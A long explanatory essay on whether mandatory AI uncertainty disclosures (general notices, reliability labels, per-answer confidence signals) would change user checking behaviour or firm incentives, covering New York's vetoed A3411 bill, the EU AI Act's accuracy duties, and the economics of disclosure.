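# Would mandatory uncertainty disclosure for AI answers change what users do or what firms build?

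## What an uncertainty disclosure is and what governments have asked for

An uncertainty disclosure is any statement by an AI product to its user about how likely its output is to be wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, systems that write text by predicting one word or part of a word after another. They produce false sentences, which developers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones, so a reader with no other source may accept a wrong answer (overreliance) or grow wary and reject a right one (underreliance). In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) mention an American lawyer who received professional sanctions for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

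Some AI products already show a short caution on screen. Lawmakers have argued over whether to make disclosure compulsory and what firms should have to disclose. New York's legislature passed a bill in March 2026, and the governor vetoed it that November. The European Union has enacted a duty that does not yet apply. India's government issued an advisory in 2024 and withdrew half of it within two weeks. These measures require quite different things.

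### Three kinds of disclosure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and the chatbot answers that the maximum is 4 grams.

A general notice is a fixed message shown with every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The user would see the same words below a poem, a recipe or a dangerously wrong dose.

A reliability label is a figure or grade for a whole AI system, measured on a set of test questions. For example, it might read "This assistant answered 88% of 1,000 test questions about medicines correctly" (the figure is invented). A user could use the label to compare two assistants and to judge roughly how often their answers will be wrong, but not to tell whether the paracetamol answer is wrong. The figure depends heavily on the questions. Tao and colleagues report that gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025,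 got about 20% right on one set of factual questions and nearly 60% on another.

A confidence signal is a number, word or highlight that shows how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be right. The paracetamol answer might read "4 grams (95% likely to be correct)" or "probably 4 grams", or have a coloured band behind the figure. The signal's appeal is that it can change between that answer and the next one, about a rarer drug.

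The burden on the firm rises in the same order. Any firm can print a general notice without learning anything about its product. A reliability label requires the firm to test the product, and a confidence signal requires it to produce a new, informative estimate with every answer.

### How a confidence signal is made

The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities that the model gives its words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next and then picks one. If, after "The maximum is", it gives "4" a probability of 0.90 and then gives "grams" 0.95, the probability of the phrase "4 grams" is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Longer answers get lower probabilities because more numbers are multiplied, so researchers often use perplexity, a measure that averages over the length of the text. Both measures apply to a particular wording,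 which is a weakness because the model splits an answer's probability among its possible wordings, such as "4 grams", "4,000 mg" and "eight 500 mg tablets". Tao and colleagues also point out that firms tend to hide these probabilities from outside customers. That hampers academics more than it would hamper a mandate, since a firm can read its own model's probabilities.

A simpler method is to ask the model directly. The developer adds an instruction such as "give your confidence from 0 to 100", and the model writes a number after its answer. But the model generates that number as text, just as it generated the dose, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the number matches how often its answers are correct.

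A softer version drops the number and has the model hedge in ordinary words, which leaves the reader to decide how likely "probably" is. To measure how people interpret such hedges, Tao and colleagues had four models write hedged answers at five intended levels of confidence, then paid online workers to score 10,000 of the expressions from 0 to 100, with five workers scoring each. For each level, they averaged the scores of the workers who had followed the instructions most carefully and discarded any score more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 scores. Carelessness explains some of the loss, since some workers gave 100 to flat refusals to answer, which the instructions said to score 0. But chatbot customers include careless readers too, so a firm that hedged in words could not count on everyone interpreting its words the same way.

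The remaining method, measuring agreement among repeated answers, takes the most computing. The developer asks the model the same question ten times, letting the wording vary, and groups the replies by meaning. If eight say 4 grams and two say 3 grams, agreement is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy turns the whole spread into one number, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of replies in each group. With natural logarithms it is 0 when all ten agree, 0.50 for the split of eight and two, and 2.30 when no two agree. Grouping by meaning avoids the problem of wording, but ten answers take about ten times the computing of one. The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. If it learned the wrong dose from its training text, it may well give that dose all ten times.

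Whichever method a firm picks, the resulting signal can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that answers ten questions and gets seven right could attach three different signals to those same ten answers.

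| Signal | Marks on the seven right answers | Marks on the three wrong answers | Calibration error (0 is best) | Discrimination (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all seven | 70% on all three | 0 | 0.50 |
| Timid | 60% on all seven | 50% on all three | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all three | 0 | 0.86 |

The calibration error in the table is known as expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. For the timid signal, the seven answers at 60% were all right, a gap of 0.4, and the three at 50% were all wrong, a gap of 0.5, so the error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. The discrimination score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher mark than a randomly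 chosen wrong answer, with ties counting half.

The flat signal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Showing 70% on every answer gives the user the same information as a single reliability label of 70%. With the timid signal, a user could pick out every error, but only after working out that 60% means right and 50% means wrong, which nobody would guess. With the mixed signal, the user can accept five answers as they stand and look up the other five, three of which are wrong.

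Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems. Tao and colleagues tested gpt-5-mini on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. Confidence estimated from repeated answers had a calibration error of 0.13, against 0.32 for the numbers the model stated when asked, but the stated numbers were slightly better at discrimination, 0.74 to 0.71. On SimpleQA, a harder set, the hedging in the model's ordinary prose had a calibration error of 0.48, and telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced that to 0.34. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a lawmaker who wanted a "good" confidence signal would have to decide whether that meant good calibration or good discrimination.

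### New York's bill and its veto

No such decision arose in New York, because the bill there concerned a general notice. The bill grew out of a chatbot's false claims about legislators. In spring 2024 someone sent City & State, a publication on New York politics, a screenshot of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. The user had typed a state legislator's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. Reporters tried the same with more than a dozen legislators from both parties. For most of them, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024), the chatbot made up allegations, investigations and lost committee posts. In one reply it also made up a state senator. The real people it made false claims about included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who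 led the two legislative panels that consider AI bills.

Meta's spokesperson replied that the company already told users, inside the product, that the AI might return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs. So by Meta's account, some general notice was in place when the chatbot produced these stories. The reporters also found that the errors depended on phrasing. When asked directly whether a given person had been accused of harassment, the chatbot often replied correctly that it could find nothing. The free version of ChatGPT, given a name and the same two words, invented no allegations. A reliability label might have shown users that the two products differed, at least if the test had included questions about people, and a good confidence signal might have helped them distinguish invented allegations from correct replies. The general notice that Vanel and Gonzalez proposed to require could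 have done neither.

The New York bill, A3411 in the Assembly and S934 in the Senate, followed two earlier bills from the 2023–24 session. The January 2025 draft, included in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025), would have required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". It set a penalty of $25,000, according to *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which traces the changes. Legislators later softened the bill by dropping "inappropriate" and the requirement to remind users consistently, renaming the warning a notice, and cutting the penalty to $1,000.

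The shortened final text of the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that its outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for each user who was not shown the notice. The duty would have begun 90 days after the bill became law. It would have covered systems that make images, video and audio as well as text, including tools that a business uses only internally. Firms would not have had to measure or publish how often their systems err.

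The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025). Almost nobody voted against it. Opposition came from outside the legislature, much of it over the summer, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, asked for a veto on 11 August. Its letter, *NY* (2026), argued that a notice that every output may be inaccurate gives "little practical guidance regarding when caution is warranted". Such a notice has no discrimination, in the sense defined above, because it is the same for every output. The council also predicted that some customers would stop noticing the warning and others would distrust accurate information about their own accounts.

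Two weeks later the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made its own request. CCIA (2026) complained of vague terms, users tuning out repeated warnings and a possible conflict with free-speech law. Its letter also quoted "consistently apprise" and "inappropriate", words that legislators had struck out in June 2025, probably because the official summary on the State Senate's website still used "consistently apprise". CCIA relied on that phrase to argue that a voice assistant might have to speak a warning before each response. Even so, the final text still left unclear how a voice product could "display" anything, a problem the fintech group also raised.

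The Business Council, the state's business lobby, added an objection in *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* that seems to have counted for more. It argued that accuracy means little for an image generator or a creative-writing tool, so the notice would appear on products where it made no sense. It also objected to penalties set without regard to harm. NetChoice, another technology trade association, called the definition of AI too broad. State disclosure records show that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

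Hochul vetoed the bill on Friday 20 November 2026. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counts it among 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills. Hochul wrote that she favoured "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She was particularly worried that it covered artistic and expressive content that nobody means as fact. The fintech group had also used the phrase "one-size-fits-all" in August.

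Hochul's objections are to the bill's breadth. In the reasons Campbell reports, she does not argue that a notice on a factual chatbot would be useless or that users are better off without one. Vanel took the veto as a disagreement about "the how" and hopes to work out a compromise with the governor's office in 2027. A version limited to general-purpose chatbots would address much of what Hochul wrote.

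The bill would also have changed less than the fight over it suggests. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already shows users such a notice. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's X, had its warning in the terms of service and not on the screen where people type. The bill would have moved that warning to the screen and changed little about ChatGPT's. Millions of people have therefore already used chatbots under roughly the conditions the bill prescribed, which makes the effect of a mandate easier to predict.

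### Duties elsewhere

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, requires firms to reveal more than New York's bill does, but to a different reader. Its accuracy rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare the systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

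That is in substance a reliability label, but it goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer would learn how accurate its screening software is, but these articles wouldn't give that information to an applicant the software rejects. The articles don't name a metric. They leave the provider to declare the "relevant" ones and direct the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so the user with the paracetamol question would normally get no disclosure under this part of the Act.

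Nobody has to comply yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it when it took effect on 27 July. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard in the set, on quality management, by the time of the update. For some time, therefore, there will be no record of whether the European duty changes anything.

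India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology went further on 1 March 2024, when it told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly unreliable. After an outcry from technology entrepreneurs, the ministry replaced the text on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement but keeping the labelling and suggesting that platforms use a pop-up to tell users about the risk. The ministry set no test or figure for reliability, so this too is a general notice, and it was issued as an advisory rather than legislation. Italy's competition authority has accepted commitments from AI firms to warn users about hallucinations, and US regulators, in rules on health software, have asked developers for something closer to a reliability label.

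All of these differ from the notice that lawmakers have adopted most readily, which tells people they are talking to an AI but not how reliable its answers are. Twelve American states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all of them require this notice. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. Cooley notes that the EU has applied a similar rule to new chatbots since August 2026.

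People do confuse a duty to identify the machine with a duty to warn about errors. The Business Council urged New York to copy a Colorado provision that waives disclosure where any reasonable person would realise they were dealing with an AI. That exemption is sensible for the first duty but makes little sense for the second, because a person can know they are using ChatGPT and still have no idea whether its answer of 4 grams is right.

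None of these measures requires a chatbot firm to put a confidence signal on individual answers, the only form of disclosure that could tell users which answers to doubt. Whether governments should require that signal, a label, or even the plain notice depends on how users and firms respond. Users might check and reject answers in a way that leaves them with fewer mistakes. Firms might build differently, for instance by training their systems to abstain (decline a question instead of guessing). Either effect could occur without the other. Shoppers may ignore a published error rate that still embarrasses a company into fixing its product. A notice that costs nothing to print gives the company no particular reason to change the product.

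## The case for a mandate: informed users and disciplined firms

Supporters of a mandate argue that users who know how likely an answer is to be wrong will spend their checking time where it matters, and that a firm that must reveal its errors will work harder to reduce them.

### What disclosure is worth to a user

A user with a chatbot's answer can rely on it or check it first. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and always finds the error if there is one, while a wrong answer that the user relies on takes an hour to fix. If the answer has probability p of being right, a user who relies on it without checking loses (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. Checking saves time on average when (1 − p) × 60 is greater than 2, which means when p is below about 0.967.

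By that rule, even a fairly accurate chatbot needs constant checking. If 90% of its answers are right and the user can't tell which, relying on an unchecked answer wastes 6 minutes on average and checking it takes 2, so the user should check every answer even though nine checks in ten will find nothing wrong.

If the chatbot also had a confidence signal that accurately marked 80% of its answers as 98% likely to be right and the other 20% as 58% likely, it would be no more accurate overall, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 is still 0.90. But the user could accept the answers marked 98%, losing an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on each, and spend 2 minutes checking each answer marked 58%. The average time per answer would fall to 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.36 minutes, about a third less than if the user checked everything.

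A general notice can't do this. A user who thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time already checks every answer and learns nothing from the notice. The notice helps only a user who believed the accuracy was above 96.7%, and only if it lowers that belief to below 96.7%. The table shows the cost per answer and the number of wrong answers accepted per 100 when the true accuracy is 90%.

| User's own estimate of accuracy | No disclosure | General notice that brings the estimate below 96.7% | Confidence signal |
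|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 minutes, 0 accepted errors | No change, as the estimate was already below | 1.36 minutes, 1.6 accepted errors |
| 99% | 6 minutes, 10 accepted errors | 2 minutes, 0 accepted errors | 1.36 minutes, 1.6 accepted errors |

A notice that worked would save the trusting user 4 minutes per answer, and replacing it with a signal would save only another 0.64 minutes. So if a sentence on the screen made people check answers, New York's bill would have given the users who most needed it most of the benefit. The case for requiring anything more elaborate depends heavily on such notices failing.

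A user who relies on the signal will also miss some errors that checking every answer would have caught. The time saved is worth those extra errors in this example, but a regulator who counted only mistakes would conclude that the signal had harmed careful users.

A notice can also do harm. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, it would be sensible for a user never to check, losing 1.2 minutes per answer. A notice that led that user to check every answer would raise the loss to 2 minutes. A reliability label avoids this problem if the test questions resemble the user's own, because it shows whether the chatbot is accurate enough to use without checking.

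How much a signal helps depends on the stakes. The two marks in the example change what a well-informed user does only when a wrong answer is as bad as losing about 5 to 100 minutes. Below that range, even an answer marked 58% isn't worth a 2-minute check, and above it, answers marked 98% need checking too. The stakes of a question about a paracetamol dose are well above the range, so the user would need a signal that could separate 98% from 99.99%.

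All these figures are optimistic because they assume that a check always finds the error. If checks caught only half the errors, users would lose an average of 5 minutes an answer by checking everything and 3.88 by using the signal. The signal would save more time because spending 2 minutes checking an answer that is probably right would be even less worthwhile. But users would still lose an average of 14.6 minutes on each answer marked 58%, even after checking it, and might do better to take such questions elsewhere.

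Reading the signal takes time as well. In *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) argue that a full assessment should count against it the time people spend processing the information. In the example, the signal saves a careful user 0.64 minutes, or 38 seconds, per answer. A user who needed longer than that to interpret it would be better off without it.

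Many people probably don't know a chatbot's average accuracy, though the careful user discussed so far does. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in a simulated market of AI systems who received no disclosure used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, has written standards for AI financial products that follow much the same reasoning. It calls for specific information at the moment of each recommendation, with more detail when the stakes are higher, and rejects generic disclaimers such as "results may vary" as a substitute. It says a recommendation should come with "an indication of the confidence level or data currency". The "or" leaves a large loophole, because a firm could state the date of its data and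 omit its confidence level.

Under the same standards, answers should also link to sources, which makes them faster to check. If a link cut the time for a check from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, checking every answer would take half a minute per answer, far less than the 1.36 minutes achieved with the signal. Where a reliable source exists, a lawmaker might help users more by requiring a link to it.

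### Why good firms may not disclose by themselves

Anyone who argues that a mandate would discipline firms has to explain why a law is necessary. If users value accuracy, a firm with an accurate product should want to tell them about it.

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how trade can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The lemons are bad used cars. In the model, put here in dollars, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars leave the market, and the average car left is worth $562.50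 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

Unlike a car owner, an AI firm chooses how good its product will be, so the more relevant part of Akerlof's argument is about that choice. When buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, most of the return on good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. If people believe that "chatbots are right about 90% of the time", a firm that spends heavily on halving its errors mostly improves the reputation of chatbots in general. Loewenstein and colleagues draw the related conclusion that sellers will develop the qualities buyers can observe and neglect the rest. Users can see that a chatbot is fast and fluent, but they miss errors in answers they don't check.

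Still, the comparison exaggerates the problem. A used car is a single purchase, whereas many people use the same chatbot every day, catch some of its mistakes and tell their friends. The lemons argument is stronger when users never find out that an answer was wrong.

It also assumes that a good seller has no way to prove quality. A lecturer at MIT describes the results with and without such proof as "roughly inverses". Suppose four chatbots score 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% on a test that users trust, and users know the four scores but not which firm has which. While all four firms are silent, users expect the average, about 81%, from each. The best firm gains by publishing its 95%. Users then expect about 77% from the remaining three, so the firm with 90% publishes too. Users now expect 70% from the last two, so the firm with 80% publishes. Users can then work out that the silent firm scored 60%.

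Economists call this process unraveling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1979) showed that in equilibrium buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument about warranties in 1981. If the argument held in real markets, a mandate would be redundant, because the only firm with something to hide would already have revealed that by staying silent.

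The weak point is what buyers infer from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act.

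A laboratory game is a simple setting, but its result about feedback weakens the case for voluntary disclosure by AI firms. Chatbot users hardly ever learn which test results a firm chose not to publish, so they have little chance to become suspicious.

Field evidence also suggests that people fail to notice what sellers leave out. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on films that studios released without first showing them to critics, usually because they expected bad reviews. Those films initially did better than films that critics had seen and disliked. Makers of fattier salad dressings chose not to use nutrition labels until the United States required them, and sales of those dressings then fell.

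Another reason even the best firm might stay quiet is that advertising its accuracy also draws attention to its errors. A cigarette company with a lower-nicotine brand could advertise that its rivals are more dangerous, but the advertisement would remind smokers that cigarettes are dangerous. Similarly, a firm whose chatbot is right 95% of the time can't advertise that figure without telling customers that one answer in twenty is wrong, while its rivals admit to nothing. A mandate removes that disadvantage because every firm must publish its error rate.

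Policymakers could help credulous buyers without making disclosure compulsory. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, recommends that they help customers understand "the sound of silence", or what a firm's failure to disclose may imply. A regulator could do this for AI by publishing a list of products whose makers have supplied no test results. That would be cheaper than a mandate and might be enough for business customers, who have staff to read such lists. It seems much less likely to reach someone who has just opened a free chatbot on a phone.

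Neither approach works if nobody can verify the information. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that compulsory disclosure of unverifiable facts would be useless for closing the information gap between sellers and buyers. A regulator can verify a reliability label by running the test again. One wrong answer doesn't disprove a 95% confidence signal, but checking a thousand answers marked 95% would show whether about 95% of them were right. So a mandate could discipline firms only if someone had access to enough answers and could establish which were right.

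### When disclosure enters people's decisions

Requiring firms to disclose information is only the first step. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, describe a cycle that can fail at several points: the firm publishes the information, users take it in and act differently, and the firm notices and changes its product. They call a policy effective only if the firm's response significantly advances the law's purpose. Shoppers who read a label, switch to cookies with less fat and then eat twice as many have responded to disclosure without becoming healthier.

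For this cycle to work, the information has to become part of how people already make decisions. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that it must therefore help with something the user wants, be available in a usable form when and where the user decides, and be easy enough to understand. The same conditions apply to the firm, which must care about its users' reactions, be able to act on them and interpret them correctly. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) say the most important condition for success is that the information fits into the decisions of both users and firms.

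Of eight American disclosure policies that Fung, Graham and Weil examined, only company financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades rated high for both users and disclosers. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a grade from A to C at the entrance. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat, they know letter grades from school, and a restaurant with a C can lose revenue. At the other extreme, American employers must give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals. In one study, workers could understand only about 60% of the information, and even those who understood it often had no easy way to change jobs.

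A confidence signal does well by these standards. It appears beside the answer when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and a percentage is at least familiar. Its value depends on how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A reliability label, by contrast, has to reach people when they choose a chatbot, so it is of little use to an employee whose company has already chosen one.

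The general notice is in the right place and easy to understand, but its advice is vague. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used after 2001 had the same problem, which is partly why Fung, Graham and Weil count them as a notorious failure. At the blue level, the government told citizens to "be alert to suspicious activity". "Check important information" is a little more specific, but users still have to guess which information is important.

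AI firms can measure the effects of disclosure and change their products more easily than firms in older industries. A chatbot firm can show an uncertainty signal to half its users, compare their behavior with that of the other half, and change the product within weeks. A food company that sells less of a sugary cereal may not know whether the label or a competitor's advertising was responsible, and a carmaker may need three or four years to redesign an unsafe model.

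The firm may not care about the user reactions it observes, though. Fung, Graham and Weil point out that firms ignore reactions that don't affect their own goals. A polluting factory, for example, has little reason to respond when its neighbours move away. In the checking example, users benefit from the signal by checking the doubtful fifth of the answers, and they can do that without cancelling their subscriptions. The firm loses money only if users leave or use the product less. A confidence signal could therefore work as intended for users and put hardly any pressure on the firm. A label that made people switch chatbots would put pressure on the firm even if nobody checked more answers.

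Others can apply the pressure even if ordinary users don't. Few borrowers looked at the lending data that American banks must publish, but community groups used it to document racial discrimination and negotiate better practices. City & State's comparison of Meta AI with ChatGPT was a small example of the same pressure. Published error rates would make such comparisons much easier for journalists and rival firms.

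### Firms that respond when users don't

Loewenstein and colleagues go further and argue that firms often improve their products even when consumers show little sign of reacting. They call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. They cite some evidence from restaurant menus, as well as energy labels on household appliances. The labels had fairly weak effects on what people bought, but European manufacturers improved their products so much after labelling began that regulators had to add grades above A. Other influences could explain part of that improvement.

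All three describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, and Sunstein promoted it as head of the White House office that reviews regulations, which makes their concession that consumers often ignore it more credible. But they are unsure why firms respond to disclosure. They suggest that managers feel guilty or overestimate how closely the public is watching, and they wonder whether the effect will last once sellers find out how little customers care. AI firms would probably find out quickly, because the usage data that lets them respond to users would also show that users weren't reacting to the disclosures.

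A stronger explanation comes from inside the mutual fund industry. In *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker report interviews with 20 people who had helped produce or oversee fund disclosures. The interviewees readily admitted that few ordinary investors read a prospectus, but said it still disciplines the fund. A lawyer can tell a portfolio manager who has drifted from the stated strategy, "This is in your prospectus", and the annual update makes several departments compare the fund's disclosures with its practices.

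The interviewees were mostly lawyers, compliance officers and others who work on disclosure, so they may overrate its importance, and interviews alone can't measure how much better the funds behave. Lytton and Tucker also say the effect depends on credible enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and on the threat of shareholder lawsuits. Yet this explanation requires only that managers fear being caught in a false statement, not that they are mistaken about their customers.

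That fear arises only if the required statement could turn out to be false. If a firm had to declare what share of a set of medical questions its assistant answered correctly, say 88%, someone would have to test each new version and tell the engineers when the figure had dropped. The warning "Outputs may be inaccurate" is true of every chatbot on the market and will stay true however careless or careful the firm becomes.

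## The case against a mandate

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) object to mandatory disclosure as a method, whatever the product. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they collected several hundred disclosure statutes from California, Michigan and Illinois, reviewed the research on whether such laws work, and concluded that the method "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They criticize laws that force one party to give another a standard set of facts, but they don't claim that information is useless.

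### A chain with weak links

For a mandate to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information and firms have to supply it in substance as well as in form. People then have to read it, understand it and act on it. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers choose disclosure for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. A "trouble story" creates pressure to act, and disclosure costs the government almost nothing and looks harmless. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. New York's AI bill fits this account well. It began after a chatbot made up claims about legislators, it would have cost the state very little, and almost nobody voted against it.

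Even well-meaning firms may fail to convey uncertainty clearly, because risk is hard to put into words. European guidelines told drug makers to call a side effect "common" if it affects 1–10% of the people who take the medicine. Patients took the word to mean about 45% on average, and doctors about 25%. If a regulator prescribed "probably" or "possibly" for AI answers, users could misread those words too. Firms that don't mean well can comply while disclosing very little. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect the care.

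A mandate's main weakness is that it relies on users to act on what firms disclose. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of the book that grew out of the article, cites some of the book's evidence that people avoid making decisions or make them with little effort. In one study, half of patients wanted the doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour designing their retirement portfolio. Richard Posner, a prominent federal judge, recalled of the papers for a home loan, "I didn't read, I just signed".

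Even a good disclosure competes with others for people's attention. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a mortgage form that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, redesigned with care and tested successfully in the laboratory. Borrowers at a real closing receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms. They compare attention to common land that every lawmaker uses and none looks after. A New York legislator voting on the AI notice, for example, had no particular reason to count the state's other disclosure duties. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, lists duties enacted there within about a year that cover personalised prices, social media and mental health, and AI-generated performers in advertisements.

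Bubb replies that most of this evidence concerns long documents meant to help someone deliberate over a complicated choice, and is much less relevant to a simple grade posted in a window. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades seem to have worked, and Bubb cites a study that found a 20% fall in food-borne illness there. Similar schemes did badly elsewhere. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and in New York City a restaurant's score one year did little to predict its later scores. Ben-Shahar and Schneider infer that accurate grades are hard to produce, while Bubb would rather ask what Los Angeles did differently. Bubb's response seems better, since the problem in the other two cities was the inspections, but it offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a reliability label would fail in the same way as San Diego's grades if every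 chatbot got an A.

Another scholar, replying in The Regulatory Review, also accused the pair of ignoring cases in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb is less enthusiastic about disclosure, and expects that judging mandates one by one would lead to the repeal of many.

Bubb's analysis of cigarette warnings also contains an objection that applies fairly well to general notices. In a survey, smokers estimated how many of every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer is about 50, and 41.5% guessed too low. A frightening picture on the packet tends to raise everyone's estimate, so it corrects that minority but makes the other 58.5% less accurate. "AI can make mistakes" likewise moves estimates in only one direction, whereas a figure such as 88% can correct both users who guessed too high and those who guessed too low.

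Ben-Shahar and Schneider also observe that people facing a hard choice mostly want advice and have little use for data. This is a serious problem for a reliability label, because the user must work out what 88% implies for a question about paracetamol. It is less of a problem for a confidence signal that amounts to advice to check this particular dose.

Opponents of a mandate are less convincing when they argue that intermediaries such as reviewers and consumer groups don't need one. The community groups that exposed discrimination in American lending used data that banks had to publish by law.

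### Warnings that make advice worse

The best-known evidence that a notice can do harm comes from an experiment with jars of coins. Even people who doubt that a notice will help often assume that it can't hurt. George Loewenstein, who helped run the experiment, is sympathetic to disclosure and later co-wrote the favourable review with Sunstein and Golman.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid volunteers to estimate accurately the value of jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

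| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when they knew the estimators had been told, so disclosure moved the guesses further in the direction that paid the advisers. According to Cain and colleagues, the advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been given fair warning.

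The estimators' half of the problem is partly due to anchoring, in which a number pulls people's later guesses towards it even when they know the number is worthless. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which shares the article's title, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses leaned towards that year.

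Follow-up work has mostly refined the result. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found evidence for both of the advisers' motives, and found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. It concluded that mandatory disclosure can still aggravate the conflict of interest, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

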